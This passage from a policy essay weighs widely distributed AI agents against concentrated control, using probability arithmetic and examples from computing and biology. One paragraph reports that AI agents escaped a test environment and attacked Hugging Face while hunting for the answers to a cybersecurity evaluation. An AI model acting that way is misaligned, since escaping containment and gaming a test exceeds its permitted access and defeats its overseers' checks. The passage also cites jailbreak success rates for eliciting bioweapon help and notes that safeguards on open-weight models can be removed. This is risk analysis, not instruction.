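Companies and governments would have agents too, and could use them to overwhelm a public consultation or pose as citizens who had pledged to join a strike. If the pledges passed through a company's computers, the authorities might also demand the names. But large organisations already have staff, lawyers and a chain of command, so easier coordination should help them less than it helps a thousand tenants who have never met. Madison expected elected state governments to organise armed citizens against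 a tyrant. Agents might give citizens a little of that organisation without a government, and this difference from guns supports the proposal more than any other.

### One person among billions

David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute accepts that AI should be widely available but rejects the idea that this makes it safe. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, he asks readers to imagine giving all 8.3 billion people on Earth "very big guns" in the hope that good people would outshoot the bad ones. During the Cold War, strategists spent careers looking for a stable balance between two nuclear powers. Wroe sees no reason to assume that billions of people would find one easily, or before criminals and terrorists had done lasting damage.

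The size of the population matters because even very rare behaviour becomes likely in a large enough group. Let p be the chance that one person uses an agent to cause a catastrophe, and N the number of people with agents. The chance that a given person does not cause one is 1 − p. If people act independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With N at 8.3 billion, the results are as follows.

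| Chance per person | Expected number of catastrophes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 8.3 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.83 | 56% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.083 | 8% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.0083 | 0.8% |

If p is one in a billion, a catastrophe is almost certain. To cut the total chance to 1 per cent, defenders would have to stop about 99.9 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

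The formula assumes that everyone has the same p, including infants and people who would never hurt anyone, although a small number of people probably account for nearly all the risk. It sets no time period, and if p is a yearly chance, the risk recurs every year. It also treats people as independent, although they share the same technology. Suppose, for example, that there is an even chance that a catastrophic weapon is impossible to make, and that otherwise p is two in a billion. The average p is still one in a billion, but the chance of a catastrophe falls to about 50 per cent. Most importantly, nobody knows p, and the table shows that the answer depends almost entirely on it.

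The same arithmetic can count against concentrating control of AI. If ten organisations control all the powerful AI and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of trying to seize power with it, the chance that at least one tries is about 40 per cent. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could abuse the AI, but those who keep it may have more opportunity to do so.

Guns may pass Wroe's test better than AI because one person with a gun can do only limited harm. In Las Vegas in 2017, a single gunman killed 60 people. Countries with many guns survive such massacres, but a society could not be as permissive with a weapon that let one person kill millions.

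### Whether dangerous weapons justify concentrated power

The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* takes Wroe's worry much further. A weapon is offence-dominant when defending against it is impossible or prohibitively expensive. The post argues that advanced AI could make such weapons cheap, and that threats of retaliation work less well as more people have these weapons. Defenders would have to prepare for every kind of attack, while an attacker could look for a gap or start two pandemics at once. The post concludes that a central authority, probably the United States and China together, would have to control advanced AI before it spread, though ordinary people could still use versions that the authority had made safe.

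The post accepts that this would leave everyone else at the mercy of a few rulers, but suggests that ordinary people might still live well. If AI made goods extremely cheap, a few slightly generous rulers could support everyone. A commenter replies that powerful people also enjoy dominating others, and that this desire is often stronger than generosity. The commenter argues that the masses became politically important when a peasant with a firearm could kill a knight, and that cheap offence-dominant weapons are "a good thing" because ordinary people need the power to threaten their rulers.

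The commenter is right to distrust the generosity of rulers nobody can remove, but the history of muskets and Athenian rowers suggests that being needed mattered more than being armed.

Weapons of mass destruction would also make poor bargaining tools for citizens. A threat gives people leverage over a ruler only if the ruler believes they won't carry it out once he gives in. Someone who wants to release a virus whatever the government does gives other citizens no leverage. Feuding families could deter one another partly because they knew whom to punish, whereas investigators might never trace an epidemic to its source. A government that thought any citizen could kill millions would also have a strong reason to watch everyone.

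Wroe prefers a position between these two, in which accountable, elected governments regulate access to AI. He denies that authoritarian control is the only alternative to open distribution. Like Zuckerberg's approach, his still requires citizens to trust those governments with more powerful AI than citizens have themselves.

The post's argument depends on there being at least one cheap, catastrophic weapon with no adequate defence. The usual reply is that if everyone has an agent, defenders have agents too, but whether that is enough depends on the weapon.

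### Defenders in computing and in biology

A single software fix can protect everyone who installs it. Zuckerberg argues that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find and fix its flaws. He expects AI eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. If personal agents were widely distributed, they could also look after the many small systems that no expert has time for, such as a clinic's old server. A few well-defended institutions could not easily do this.

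The attack on Hugging Face supports both sides. There was no human attacker. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. But Zuckerberg points out that Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to fix the security holes.

An attacker needs only one open flaw, so defenders have to fix nearly all of them. Suppose a system has 20 flaws and defenders have a 95 per cent chance of fixing each one before attackers find it. The chance that at least one stays open is 64 per cent. If the chance of fixing each flaw rises to 99.9 per cent, the chance that at least one stays open falls to 2 per cent. So even if Zuckerberg's prediction is right in the long run, a dangerous period could come first. Wroe wants cautious releases so that defenders can keep up. Yank-Jacobs notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all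 called for "pacing" AI development in September 2026, but Zuckerberg did not join them.

The reply is much weaker in biology, because nobody can send a repair to eight billion bodies overnight. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, but Britain did not approve the first fully tested vaccine until December. If infections doubled every week from 100 people, they would reach about 1.6 million in 14 weeks, so even a much faster response might come too late. A personal agent could advise its user to stay at home, but it could not make them immune.

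Biological attackers do face obstacles that hackers do not. They need equipment, practical skill and the physical materials that Zuckerberg wants governments to control. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely used them, perhaps because doing so is less profitable than cybercrime.

Zuckerberg wants laboratories to keep reducing the biological and chemical risks in their models, and he would adjust his strategy if harmful examples began to emerge. Wroe overstates this concession in writing that Zuckerberg exempted biological threats from his balance of power. Waiting for harmful examples is reasonable only when the first one is small, and with an engineered disease it might not be.

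Safeguards on hosted models help but are imperfect. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to trick a model into helping with biological weapons succeeded 2.9 per cent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 24 times with GPT-6.2 Astra would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The company might notice and close the account before then, and someone who got a forbidden answer would still have much to do before they had a working weapon. With an open-weight model there is no account to close, and Wroe stresses that users can remove the safeguards. Wide access to general-purpose agents is therefore much easier to defend than wide access to their most dangerous biological abilities.

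### Where the comparison with guns holds

Cheap agents, like cheap muskets, are as useful to rulers as to their subjects, and a modern government could run millions of agents. One can therefore infer little about the balance of power between citizens and the state from the price of a single agent.

Agents also resemble guns in that having one does not make its owner brave. An agent could tell a thousand workers that the others were ready to strike, but each would still have to stop work and risk being fired. Agents would probably be of little use to citizens who would not act on what they learned, just as muskets were of little use to rebels who would not stand together.

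People without agents might be worse off than they would be if nobody had one. Sharp and colleagues warn that if public services come to expect everyone to use an agent, citizens without one will be at a disadvantage. People who distrust AI may therefore use agents anyway, much as many Khoikhoi seem to have joined the Cape commandos rather than face them unarmed.
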